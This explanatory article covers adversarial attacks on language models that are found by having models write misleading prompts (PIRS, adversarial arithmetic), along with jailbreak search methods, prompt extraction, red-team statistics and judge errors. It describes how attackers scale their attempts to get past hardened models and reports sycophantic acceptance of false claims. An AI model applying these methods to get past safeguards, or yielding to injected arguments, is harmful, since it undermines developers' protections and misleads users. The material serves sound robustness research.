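# Attacks on language models found by querying the models themselves, and why full robustness has not been reached

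## What these attacks are and what full robustness would mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by continuing the text they receive, and a person who controls part of that text can lead them into error. Freeman, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) give a small example in *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*. They placed a short argument before the question "2+2=Z. What is Z?" The argument was that 2 + 2 = 4 and 4 = 5, so Z = 5. A model given this argument answered that 2 + 2 = 5.

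Freeman and colleagues asked language models to write such arguments, tested them, and kept the ones that worked, a procedure they named prompt inversion rejection sampling (PIRS). They found working attacks on every model they tested, including Google's PaLM 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, which were leading systems that year. Training a model on the attacks made it harder to mislead, but the researchers did not manage to make any model fully robust. Much stronger models have since replaced all three. Whether any successor is fully robust depends on which of at least three meanings of "robust" is used.

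### How inserted text changes an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. From all the text so far it computes a score ℓ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, or simply takes the most probable one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer y = y₁y₂…yₘ after a prompt x is therefore a product:

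P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Every factor depends on x, so a change anywhere in the prompt can change the answer. Suppose that after "2 + 2 =" the token "4" has a score of 5, the token "5" has a score of 2, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model then gives the right answer about 95% of the time. If a false argument earlier in the prompt raises the score of "5" from 2 to 6, the model gives the wrong answer about 73% of the time, even though its weights, the numbers it learned in training, haven't changed.

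Nothing in this calculation reliably separates the question from an attempt to mislead. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many security weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel.

The best-known attacks are jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. The argument about 2 + 2 is closer to what NIST calls an integrity violation, in which the attacker makes a system do its own job badly and produce what the attacker wants. It is not a jailbreak, because no restriction prevents the model from doing arithmetic. In both kinds of attack, someone searches for a text x after which the model will probably produce an output its developer does not want.

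### Searching with and without gradients

How an attacker searches for x depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which measure how a tiny change in the input affects the probability of the unwanted output. This works very well on images because a pixel can be made slightly brighter. It is harder on text because there is no token one hundredth of the way from "four" to "five", and because picking the most probable token is a step with no useful gradient. Researchers get around this by adjusting the vectors that represent tokens inside the model and moving to the nearest real token as they go.

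With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Some services also return token probabilities, which can show an attacker how close a failed attempt came, while others return only text. PIRS can work with text alone because it only needs to know whether the model under attack, called the target model, answered wrongly. Gradients are still useful against models whose weights are secret, because an attack found with them on a model with public weights sometimes transfers, meaning that it also works on another model.

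Freeman and colleagues accept that gradient attacks are usually more powerful. They chose to study readable attacks because gradient attacks tend to look like noise, unlike anything a user would type, and because a plain English argument that works on a model may reveal a more serious fault.

An attack found without gradients is not necessarily readable, though. In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024) searched for inputs that would make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, output the sentence "Your face is ugly". When the input was a direct request for an insult, the probability of that output rounded to zero. With "Your face is pretty" as the input, it was about six in a million. With a jumble of English words and stray symbols, it was 39%. The search found this jumble by mutation and selection, without gradients, and gibberish could score well because the search rewarded only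 the probability of the target sentence. PIRS attacks are mostly sensible English because a language model proposes them.

The procedure's name includes "inversion" because the attacker starts from a chosen output and works back to a prompt that would produce it, whereas a model normally runs from prompt to output. In a version that Skapars and colleagues call weak inversion, the task is to take an output y that came from some prompt x and find any x′ for which P(y | x′) is at least as high as P(y | x).

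Other researchers use "prompt inversion" to mean recovering a hidden prompt. Companies that offer a model as a service often put their own secret instructions before the user's text. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct such prompts from the target's probabilities for the next token. They recovered 27% of the test prompts given to Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, word for word. They also showed that an interface that returns only text can reveal the probabilities over many queries if it lets users raise the scores of chosen tokens. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities from many successive tokens and recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts exactly. In one test they recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the best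 earlier method. Success here requires finding the original prompt, whereas an attacker can use any input that works. This difference matters a lot when only the output text is available. In the best setting Skapars and colleagues tried, their search achieved weak inversion in 99% of cases but never recovered the original prompt.

### Adversarial arithmetic

Freeman and colleagues built a testbed they call adversarial arithmetic, which poses sums in words and inserts arbitrary misleading text before the question is complete. They chose such an elementary task because nobody can fully specify what good behaviour from a model is. At worst, they argue, doing so is as hard as specifying morality, on which people disagree. Arithmetic avoids this difficulty because the right answer is undisputed and a simple program can check for it. The attacker can still write anything in natural language. The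 arguments that models wrote for the study include miscounted bowls of fruit, misuses of imaginary numbers, long chains of algebra and bare assertions that the wrong sum is an axiom.

Checking is slightly harder than it sounds, as the paper concedes. Several of the generated arguments appeal to other number systems. The ones printed in the paper are wrong even within those systems, but a correct one is easy to write, since 2 + 2 is 11 in base 3. If the inserted text is "all numbers from here on are in base 3", then "11" is no longer obviously a mistake. Checking therefore requires deciding which inserted texts count as attacks and which change the question.

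Language models also get sums wrong when no one is attacking them. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that all the frontier models they examined became markedly less accurate as the numbers to be added grew longer. Most errors came from misaligning digits or carrying incorrectly, which together explained 92.4% of the errors of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those of OpenAI's GPT-5. An experiment on attacks therefore needs sums that the model gets right without an attack, and the 2023 study mostly used numbers from 1 to 10. The study also tested whether an attack could make the model give a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. An ordinary carrying mistake seldom produces the chosen answer, so getting that answer is good evidence that the inserted text caused the error.

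In the 2023 set-up, a wrong answer may not mean that the model was fooled. One template states that the answer is 5 and then breaks off after "Thus, 2+2=". A program built to continue text could reasonably write "5", and the prompt contains no instruction to distrust the inserted text. I think this objection has some force there, but much less against a later version of the test. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) puts the attacker's text between tags, with an instruction to ignore everything inside them, followed by a request for a two-digit sum or product. In one variant the attacker tries to make the model return the right answer plus one, and a model that complies violates that instruction.

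Both versions leave out most of what makes safety rules difficult. A chatbot that says 2 + 2 = 5 harms nobody, and its answer is clearly wrong, whereas people disagree about whether a given answer on drug doses is helpful or harmful. Refusing is the right response to a dangerous request but a failure when the task is to add two numbers, and a model can look very safe by refusing harmless requests too. Developers have also had far more reason to train models against harmful requests than against wrong sums. A success rate measured on sums therefore cannot stand in for one measured on harmful requests. Arithmetic is better suited to showing how a search for attacks works and how a defence breaks, in a case where nobody can dispute the score.

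The failures resemble sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false claim. Freeman and colleagues note the connection, since asserting that 2 + 2 = 5 can be enough to steer a model. Much stronger models still have this tendency. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) turned 504 competition problems into plausible false statements and gave them to ten models. GPT-5, the best of the ten, produced a "proof" of the false statement 29% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the worst, did so 70% of the time. Lack of ability explains some of this, though it can hardly explain failures on one-digit sums. On the proof problems, GPT-5 went along with 48% of the false statements whose true originals it could not prove, against 22% of those whose originals it could prove.

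Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used four recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to test whether sycophancy comes from a wish to please the user. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong option, and varied who made it. The models also adopted false claims from sources other than the user, and did so more often when the source seemed credible. Whether the model expected the user to see the answer made little difference. These results suggest that the models give too much weight to an assertion in the prompt, whoever made it. That explanation fits the arithmetic attacks well, since their arguments have no stated author.

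It also suggests that training the weakness away could be difficult. In a further test that mixed right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%, so the model that resisted users better was also much less likely to accept good information.

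### Three standards of robustness

The weakest standard is a low average failure rate. Testers run a set of attacks against the model and report the attack success rate, which is the share that work. This rate depends on both the model and the attacks chosen. Testing only readable arguments, for example, gives no information about how the model handles jumbles of symbols. NIST warns that such tests may miss attacks that people with more time, resources or luck would find, and that a result holds only for the moment of the test because new attacks keep appearing.

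A stricter standard is how many queries, hours or how much money an attacker needs to find a failure. A model can do badly by this standard even when its average failure rate is low. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a program can make that many attempts with little time or money. For many practical purposes, this stricter standard is the one that matters. NIST argues for testing before release on these grounds, because testing can close off many routes and make attacks take more skill or effort than would-be attackers have or are willing to spend. The amount needed depends on the attacker, though, and once someone publishes a working attack, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

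A model is fully robust if P(failure | x) stays below some agreed threshold for every permitted input x. The threshold can't be zero because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples its answers always has some chance, however small, of writing "5" after "2 + 2 =". Tests can never establish full robustness because nobody can try every input. Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different sequences of just twenty tokens. But one counterexample is enough to rule out full robustness. Freeman and colleagues measured average success rates on samples of attacks and found that some attacks still worked after training, so their models were not fully robust.

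## How inversion and rejection sampling find an attack

In PIRS, the attacker model, which writes the candidate arguments, can be the target itself or a different model. Even if training makes attacks much rarer, an attacker who samples enough arguments is still almost certain to succeed, because the chance of finding at least one that works grows with each sample.

### One round of the search on 2 + 2

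Suppose the chosen wrong answer is 5. The attacker model receives a short text that gives the problem as "2+2=Z", has the placeholder ARGUMENT on the next line, and ends "Thus, 2+2=5." Below the text is a question about the value of ARGUMENT. In one version, Freeman and colleagues also tell the model to be creative, to draw on science, mathematics, literature and logic, and to avoid the phrase "the answer is". The model might reply that two apples and two more apples make five apples.

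A program then puts this reply where the placeholder was, shortens the ending to "Thus, 2+2=" and sends the result to the target model. If the target continues with 5, the program keeps the argument. If it continues with any other number, the program discards the argument and asks the attacker model for another.

The program never examines the argument in a text, so the search keeps whatever works, whether the target was misled by the reasoning or just repeated a number it had read. One text that Freeman and colleagues' search kept lists some true facts about real numbers and then states, without justification, that 2 + 7 = 14. Another correctly works out that 9 + 6 = 15, adds 1 for no reason, and ends with a question about the value of Z and the answer 16.

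### Why asking is only roughly inverting

Inversion needs P(x | y), the probability of each prompt x given the answer y, which Bayes' rule supplies:

P(x | y) = P(y | x) P(x) / Σₓ′ P(y | x′) P(x′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it directly. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, treat this formula as the ideal. Their P(x) is the probability that the target model gives to x as ordinary text, which favours natural wording over gibberish. They also point out that running a model on a prompt is much easier than finding a prompt that produces a given output. Each run gives a matching pair of prompt and output, and they used such pairs to train a model that proposes prompts.

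PIRS needs no such training because it prompts the attacker model instead. A model that writes from left to right can't normally take account of text that comes later, so the template shows the attacker model the wrong conclusion first and then asks for the missing middle. Some developers have trained their models on this kind of task by having them restore passages deleted from a text. Freeman and colleagues say that this training can encourage a "pseudo-inversion capability" but doesn't make the inversion perfect.

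When asked for an argument that 2 + 2 = 5, the attacker model writes text that looks like one, without calculating how likely the target is to write "5" after each possible argument. The text may not change the target's answer. This is true even if the attacker and the target are the same model, since a model can't look up how it would respond to a text it hasn't yet processed. The most effective prompts may not look like arguments. When Skapars and colleagues copied the desired output into the prompt, the copy did at least as well as the original prompt in 86% of cases, before any search.

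A poor attacker model wastes attempts, but the test rejects any argument that doesn't lead the target to a wrong answer. The test doesn't help find texts that the attacker model would almost never propose, such as jumbles of symbols.

### Which arguments survive the test

Let r(x) be the probability that the attacker model proposes text x, and s(x) the probability that the target gives the chosen wrong answer after reading x. One attempt produces x and keeps it with probability r(x)s(x). Adding this up over all texts gives the probability that an attempt succeeds:

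q = Σₓ r(x) s(x)

So q is the average of s, with each text weighted by how often the attacker model proposes it. Among the texts that survive, the share of x is

P(x | kept) = r(x) s(x) / q

This is Bayes' rule again, with r as the prior and s as the likelihood. The search only has to propose, test and discard candidates, so it can draw from this distribution without calculating q.

The rates in the following table and in the worked examples below are illustrative. For simplicity, all arguments of one kind have the same chance of working.

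| Kind of argument | Share of proposals (r) | Chance of the answer 5 (s) | r × s | Share of kept arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 60% | 1% | 0.6% | 15% |
| False step-by-step working | 30% | 6% | 1.8% | 45% |
| Misuse of imaginary numbers | 10% | 16% | 1.6% | 40% |
| All | 100% | | q = 4% | 100% |

The attacker model draws from the "share of proposals" column, and the test turns those draws into draws from the last column. A perfect inverter with the same prior would draw from the last column directly.

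The last column depends on the attacker as well as the target. False working is the most common kind of kept argument, but the target is much more vulnerable to imaginary numbers, which the attacker model rarely proposes. A different template would change r, and with it the mix of kept arguments, even if the target stayed the same. A collection of PIRS attacks is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary users would type or to which weakness is worst.

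*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared rejection sampling with methods that use less computation on a related problem. The task was to find examples of rare behaviours, such as swearing, in a model's responses to fixed prompts. Rejection sampling gives exactly the right distribution, but if the behaviour has probability p, each example takes 1/p draws on average. The study drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts to get enough true examples for comparison. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took far less computation, but the responses differed a lot from those it produces without the instruction, and using more computation to choose the instruction soon stopped helping. Fine-tuning the model on true examples eventually did better, after about a million runs of the model. The experiment concerned responses, not prompts, and the model was tiny by current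 standards, so the exact amounts of computation won't carry over to PIRS. But the results do suggest that a model's unfiltered guesses are a poor substitute for filtered ones.

### How many attempts it takes

If every attempt uses a new proposal and a new answer from the target, the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q. Let E be the expected number of attempts until the first success. The search always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − q it fails and is back where it started. So E = 1 + (1 − q)E, which gives

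E = 1/q

All of n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

P(success within n attempts) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With the illustrative q of 4%, a search takes 25 attempts on average. Half of all searches succeed within 17 attempts, and 98.3% succeed within 100.

Suppose the developer then trains the model against known attacks, and q falls to 0.2%. A search of 100 attempts now succeeds only 18.1% of the time, so a tester who always stops at 100 would report a big improvement. The improvement is real, since finding an attack now takes 500 attempts on average. But an attacker who makes 2,000 attempts succeeds 98.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as with 100 attempts before the training. For small q, (1 − q)ⁿ is close to e^(−qn), so the success rate depends almost entirely on the product of q and n. An attacker can therefore offset a twentyfold reduction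 in q by making twenty times as many attempts.

How much protection this gives depends on how hard it is to make many attempts. Two thousand short sums take little compute, but harmful requests can be harder to repeat if the provider notices them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of the automated judges that score attacks, left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful queries often got accounts suspended. Limiting n by suspending accounts can help a provider as much as lowering q, as long as the attacker can't easily open new accounts or practise on another model.

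An attacker can also send the same text repeatedly, because a model that samples its answers may fail on the tenth try after nine correct answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied the probability that a given query produces an unwanted answer. Sampling many answers to each query would measure it but is expensive, so in most of their experiments they calculated the probability of a particular harmful output, or of a keyword in it, from the model's token probabilities. For n queries with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

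1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the queries are independent draws from the attacker model, this averages out to 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Sending one randomly chosen argument 100 times succeeds less often, 78% of the time instead of 98.3% with the rates in the table, because the chosen argument is usually a bare assertion, which rarely works.

Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often came from the few most dangerous queries, and that these became predictably more dangerous as the number of queries grew. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts give a developer some idea of what a longer search would find, but they assume that the later queries come from the same source as the earlier ones, which is no longer true if an attacker changes methods.

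A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. At q = 0.2%, 100 attempts find nothing 82% of the time, so this outcome does little to distinguish the hardened model from one that never fails. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 attempts to have less than a 5% chance of missing a failure rate of 1%. By the same calculation, a rate of 0.2% takes 1,497 attempts. Kaur also stresses that the rate depends on both the model and the testing procedure. A clean result from one attacker model with one template limits q only for that combination, and a better attacker may have a much higher q against the same target.

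### Why average rates mislead

These formulas apply to one question at a time. Testers usually report an average over many questions, and putting that average into these formulas can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose that half the questions in a test have q = 4% and the other half have q = 0, so that the average is 2%. If every question instead had q = 2%, 100 attempts on each would break 87% of them. With the uneven split, 100 attempts break 98.3% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall, and more attempts would never raise this above 50%. A tester who made one attempt per question would expect a 2% success rate in both cases and couldn't tell them apart.

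The same thing happens when no question is completely safe. Suppose that the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After n attempts, the expected share of unbroken questions is

∫₀¹ (1 − q)ⁿ dq = 1/(n + 1)

After 100 attempts, about 1% of the questions are still unbroken. If every question had the average success rate of 50% per attempt, the share would be about one in 10³⁰. The chance that a given question is still unbroken shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but it shrinks slowly for questions with very low success rates, so these eventually make up most of the unbroken questions.

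Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from repeated jailbreak attempts on leading models of 2024. For each harmful request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over 159 requests, it fell much more slowly for most models, roughly as a power of that number. They proved that such a power law appears when enough requests have success rates close to zero and, under mild conditions, only then. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was the exception. The attacks succeeded on every request within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no requests hard enough to slow the average decline.

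When every attempt on a question fails, testing can't show whether the success rate is very low or exactly zero. If the rate is well below one in the number of attempts, they will probably all fail, just as they would if the rate were zero. Determining whether training can remove a failure completely therefore depends partly on proof.

Comparisons between attacks can also mislead when one attack gets more attempts than the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published result in which one jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The experimenters drew 392 responses to each request for the first method and scored the most promising one, but drew only one response for the second. Even a 1% chance of success per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the two figures don't show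 which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own test on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, varying the randomness of its answers. The average success rate of a single response stayed around 20% at most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the answers became more random. Some requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working, while others worked less often. These changes roughly offset each other in the average but showed up over repeated attempts.

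### Lucky acceptances and retesting

The program keeps an argument if it works in a single test. If the target samples its answers, an argument that nearly always fails can pass by luck, and one that works 60% of the time will be rejected 40% of the time. Wrongly rejecting an argument only wastes a good attack, but a lucky pass adds a bad one to the collection, where it may later be used as training material or as evidence that the model is weak.

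In the illustrative table, 15% of the kept arguments are bare assertions that work once in a hundred tries. Trying every kept argument again would give an average success rate of

Σₓ r(x) s(x)² / q = 9.25%

This is better than the 4% for untested proposals, but much lower than someone might expect from a list of "successful attacks". The same q could also give a very different figure. If 4% of proposals always worked and the rest never did, q would still be 4%, but every kept argument would work again. Freeman and colleagues report that attacks which succeeded in their experiments typically did so consistently when they sampled the target's answer again, so their collection is closer to this second case. Luck could play a larger part on another target or after hardening.

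Retesting shows which case applies. Requiring a second success multiplies each argument's weight by s(x) once more, so bare assertions drop from 15% of the kept arguments to under 2% of those that pass twice. It is usually better to try each kept argument several more times and record how often it works. Twenty more tries is slightly fewer than the 25 attempts needed on average to find the argument. A bare assertion has an 82% chance of failing all twenty, compared with 3% for an argument from imaginary numbers. The count must exclude the success that got the argument accepted, because every kept argument has one.

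*The Instability of Safety* (2025), which examined how refusals vary from one sample to the next, found that testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of them. It recommends at least three samples per prompt, which gave the right classification about 95% of the time. Three is a sensible minimum for sorting prompts into safe and unsafe, but it is too few for measuring rare failures, because an argument that works 1% of the time would fail all three tries 97% of the time.

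Luck can also enter through the scoring. With sums, a simple program compares two numbers and hardly ever goes wrong. With harmful requests, the judge is usually another language model, and it sometimes marks a harmless answer as a successful attack. If the judge recognises a real success with probability t and wrongly flags a failure with probability f, the measured rate is

tq + f(1 − q)

as Chouldechova and colleagues set out. Take an illustrative judge that catches every real success and wrongly flags 1% of failures. When q is 4%, the measured rate is about 5%, and 19% of the apparent successes are false. After hardening cuts q to 0.2%, the measured rate is 1.2%, and 83% of the apparent successes are false. The model has become twenty times harder to attack, but the measurements show only a fourfold improvement. A search that stops at the first apparent success will usually have found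 a mistake by the judge.

Real judges can be much worse than this on difficult cases. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had already marked as harmful. Tested against these labels, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise, so accuracy over all answers would be higher. But a long search gives the judge many chances to make mistakes, and false positives disproportionately inflated the success rate of one attack that made as many as 10,000 attempts per request. Results became more reliable when the researchers collected several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first. This helps less if the judge makes the same mistake every time, in which case a person or a different judge has to check the answers.

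## Experiments on finding attacks

The 2023 arithmetic results come from models that are now obsolete, but they are easier to interpret than most later results because they don't depend on an automated judge.

### Attacks on sums

Freeman and colleagues had a large version of PaLM 2 write the arguments, then tried them on PaLM 2 models of several sizes. Each problem asked for the sum of two numbers from 1 to 10, and each argument was meant to persuade the model of an answer 1 to 10 too high. The researchers used four templates to prompt the attacker model: one for step-by-step reasoning that an expert would accept, two for creativity, and one for long-winded sophistry in the style of two examples. They tested 1,000 independently drawn arguments for each template.

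Larger models did not appear to be more robust. The trend with size was unclear and differed widely between templates. However, the experiment tested one set of attacks on several models rather than searching for attacks on each model separately. Since a large model wrote every argument, the arguments may have suited large targets better than small ones, which could have hidden some benefit of size.

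Getting a model to give a chosen wrong answer was almost as easy as getting it to give any wrong answer. In some tests with the step-by-step template, every argument that caused an error produced the chosen answer. So the arguments did more than confuse the models, although these results don't show whether a model followed the reasoning or just copied a number.

Attacks usually succeeded more often when the error was larger, although the relationship was noisy. This fits badly with the idea that the models were weighing the arguments, because an argument that 2 + 2 = 14 should be harder to believe than an argument that 2 + 2 = 5. Simple copying wouldn't explain the trend either, and Freeman and colleagues list the trends with error size among their open questions.

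They also wrote five attacks by hand and tried each on 100 random problems. One showed the model a short computer program that claimed to add two numbers but secretly also added the error, followed by the program's output. Another repeated the false equation many times. All five worked with extremely high probability on a PaLM 2 model that had not been specially trained against them. Although people could break that model by hand, the automated search was useful because it could produce tens of thousands of different attacks, far more than people would write and enough to train on.

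Petrov and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues used fixed texts in their tests, described earlier, of false mathematical claims on models from 2025 and 2026. Their results show that the weakness has lasted, but neither group searched for the texts that would work best on each model. A determined attacker would therefore probably make the models fail more often than they did in these tests.

### Whether a model is the best guide to its own weaknesses

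PIRS lets a model attack itself. Freeman and colleagues tested whether models are unusually good at this by having PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Claude 2 each write arguments and then trying every model's arguments on every model. They used only one of the creative templates for this test.

GPT-4's arguments were the most effective against every target. Claude and PaLM 2 were both more vulnerable to them than to their own arguments, so skill at writing misleading arguments seems to have mattered more than any similarity between the attacking model and the target. However, a model that is reluctant to write false arguments will look unskilled in this comparison even if it could write them well. The reason for a model's weak arguments doesn't matter to someone planning an attack, who can use a different model.

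The Claude models were the hardest to mislead. Arguments from the GPT models worked fairly well on PaLM 2 and on the GPT models themselves, but not on Claude. Because transfer was uneven, a developer couldn't have estimated Claude's weakness from results on GPT-4, or vice versa.

Freeman and colleagues also ran the GPT models with and without the common instruction "You are a helpful assistant." In most cases the instruction made a model worse at finding attacks and harder to attack, even though it doesn't mention arithmetic or deception. A result for GPT-4 therefore applies to GPT-4 with a particular set of instructions.

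Later work on harmful requests found a similar imbalance between targets. In *VERA*, Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025) took prompts that had worked on one model and tried them on others. Prompts found on Llama 2 7B, which was hard to attack, worked 63% of the time on the much less resistant Vicuna-7B. Prompts found on Google's Gemini Pro never worked on Llama 2. It isn't surprising that an attack that gets past a resistant model often works on an easier one. However, the 63% figure rests on only about 43 prompts, because the search had succeeded on 10.8% of 400 requests to Llama 2 7B.

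### Training the attacker model

PIRS leaves all the selection to the test. Training can instead move the attacker model towards the distribution that the test would select. As before, r(x) is the probability that the attacker model proposes text x, and s(x) is the chance that x produces the wanted output. A perfect inverter would propose x with probability P(x)s(x)/Z, where P(x) is the probability of x in ordinary writing and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training can aim at this distribution without calculating Z, by maximising

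F(r) = Σₓ r(x) [log s(x) + log P(x) − log r(x)]

This works because F(r) equals log Z minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between r and the perfect inverter. The divergence measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when they are the same, so F is highest when the attacker model is the perfect inverter.

The first term of F favours texts that work, the second favours natural wording, and the third favours variety. Suppose that each of the three kinds of argument in the earlier table were a single text. An attacker model that always misused imaginary numbers would succeed 16% of the time, and a perfect inverter 9.25%. But F would be about −4.1 for the attacker model and −3.2 for the inverter, because the attacker model never uses the other two arguments. A criminal who needs one working prompt would prefer the model that always misuses imaginary numbers,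 while a developer who wants to know everything wrong with a model would prefer the inverter.

Li and colleagues maximised a version of F with adjustable weights on wording and variety. The target was Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, and the attacker model was a copy of it. They first trained the copy on the pairs of prompts and outputs described earlier. The copy then wrote several prompts for each output, and a second stage of training favoured the prompts that made the output more probable. This second stage requires the target's token probabilities, so it needs more access than PIRS does.

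The second stage also showed why the training objective needs a separate term for variety. To elicit harmless passages of web text, the attacker model came to rely mostly on asking the target to repeat them. Li and colleagues then trained it again with a penalty on prompts it had already found. The attacker switched to prompts that began with relevant facts, and later to openings that led naturally into the passage.

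The researchers also tested the attacker model on 50 harmful requests. It wrote 25 prompts for each request, and they used the one that made the wanted output most likely. This succeeded on 42% of requests after the first stage of training and on 98% to 100% after the second. They compare this with 56% for GCG, a well-known gradient attack, but that figure is for an older target model and a different set of requests. Another published method had also reached 100%. The comparison between the two training stages is more informative because the target model and requests stayed the same.

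The same prompts worked on 98% of requests to a larger Llama model, but on at most 28% to GPT-4o and 26% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were other companies' leading models in 2024. The first stage of the attacker model's training had used real conversations with chatbots, some of which may have contained attacks invented by users. When Li and colleagues replaced these with wholly synthetic conversations, success fell to zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to 8% or less on GPT-4o, but stayed at 100% on the original target. The attacker model had evidently learned to exploit Llama by itself, but it may have depended on attacks invented by people for most of its success on the other companies' models.

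In another experiment, closer to the arithmetic attacks, they looked for prompts that would make Llama-3.1 8B support common misconceptions, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls. Asking about the cues matadors use to provoke a bull was enough to produce that mistake. The full method succeeded 85% of the time with 25 prompts per misconception and 93% with 75. The first stage of training alone reached 82%. Further training adds little when a target is this easy to mislead, whereas it more than doubled the success rate on requests that the target usually refused.

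Lochab and colleagues adapted the method to targets that return only text. They replaced s(x) with an automated judge's score for a single response, and they trained a separate attacker model for each harmful request. Training ran for at most ten rounds of 32 prompts, or about 320 queries per request. They tested eight targets on 400 requests. The success rate was 70% on Vicuna-7B, 53% on GPT-3.5 and 49% on Gemini Pro, but only 11% on Llama 2 7B. These rates were higher than those of every other black-box method they compared, sometimes by a very small margin. GCG, which used the weights, succeeded about three times as often on Llama 2 7B.

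Vicuna-7B was both the attacker model and one of the targets, so the results also show that a model can rewrite requests it refuses into requests it accepts.

In a separate experiment, they had the attacker model write the same number of prompts without training, and success fell from 94% to 48.5%. The untrained version is essentially PIRS with a judge, so plain sampling achieved about half the trained attacker's success rate on that test. Training without pressure towards natural wording and variety reached only 77%, which fits the formula above. An attacker model trained only on the judge's score tends to settle on a few prompts early and stop exploring.

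The method probably did poorly on Llama 2 because it learns little when every prompt fails. When a target refuses all 32 prompts in a round, the judge gives them almost the same low score, so the attacker model can't tell which came closest to working. Rejection sampling has the same problem because it learns nothing from failed prompts. A gradient attack can still measure a tiny rise in the probability of the wanted output, which is a big advantage against a model that nearly always refuses.

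### Filling in the prompt around a fixed answer

Diffusion language models can start from the answer because they don't have to write from left to right. They begin with a text in which every token is hidden and reveal tokens in any order over several steps. If someone fixes the end of the text as "so 2 + 2 = 5", the model fills in a beginning that would plausibly lead there. This is possible because the model has learned the joint probability P(x, y) of prompts x and responses y, and the probability of a prompt given a response, P(x | y), is P(x, y) divided by P(y).

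In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke and colleagues (2025) used a small, publicly available diffusion model to write 2,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests, without access to the target models. They then sent the same prompts to every target. On each of three ordinary open models, every request had at least one prompt that worked. On three versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, the success rates were 98%, 100% and 88%.

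Five other attacks did far worse on these hardened models, but most of the comparisons are uneven. One of the five made only 20 attempts per request, while Lüdke and colleagues' method had 2,000. The fairest comparison is with Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a request and also had 2,000 attempts. It reached 6%, 77% and 2% on the same three models. Lüdke and colleagues also say that their method needs far less computation than the others, but their estimate leaves out the computation needed to run the target. For someone attacking a commercial model, the 2,000 queries could easily be the largest cost.

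They then tried 100 prompts per request on GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning. The diffusion model's prompts succeeded on 53% of requests, compared with 13% for Best-of-N and 4% for GCG. That is a high rate for prompts written without reference to GPT-5, though GPT-5 is no longer a leading model and normally reasons for longer. Evidence of this kind is also scarce. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, found only four published papers that used diffusion to attack language models, and they describe closed frontier models as a remaining gap for such attacks.

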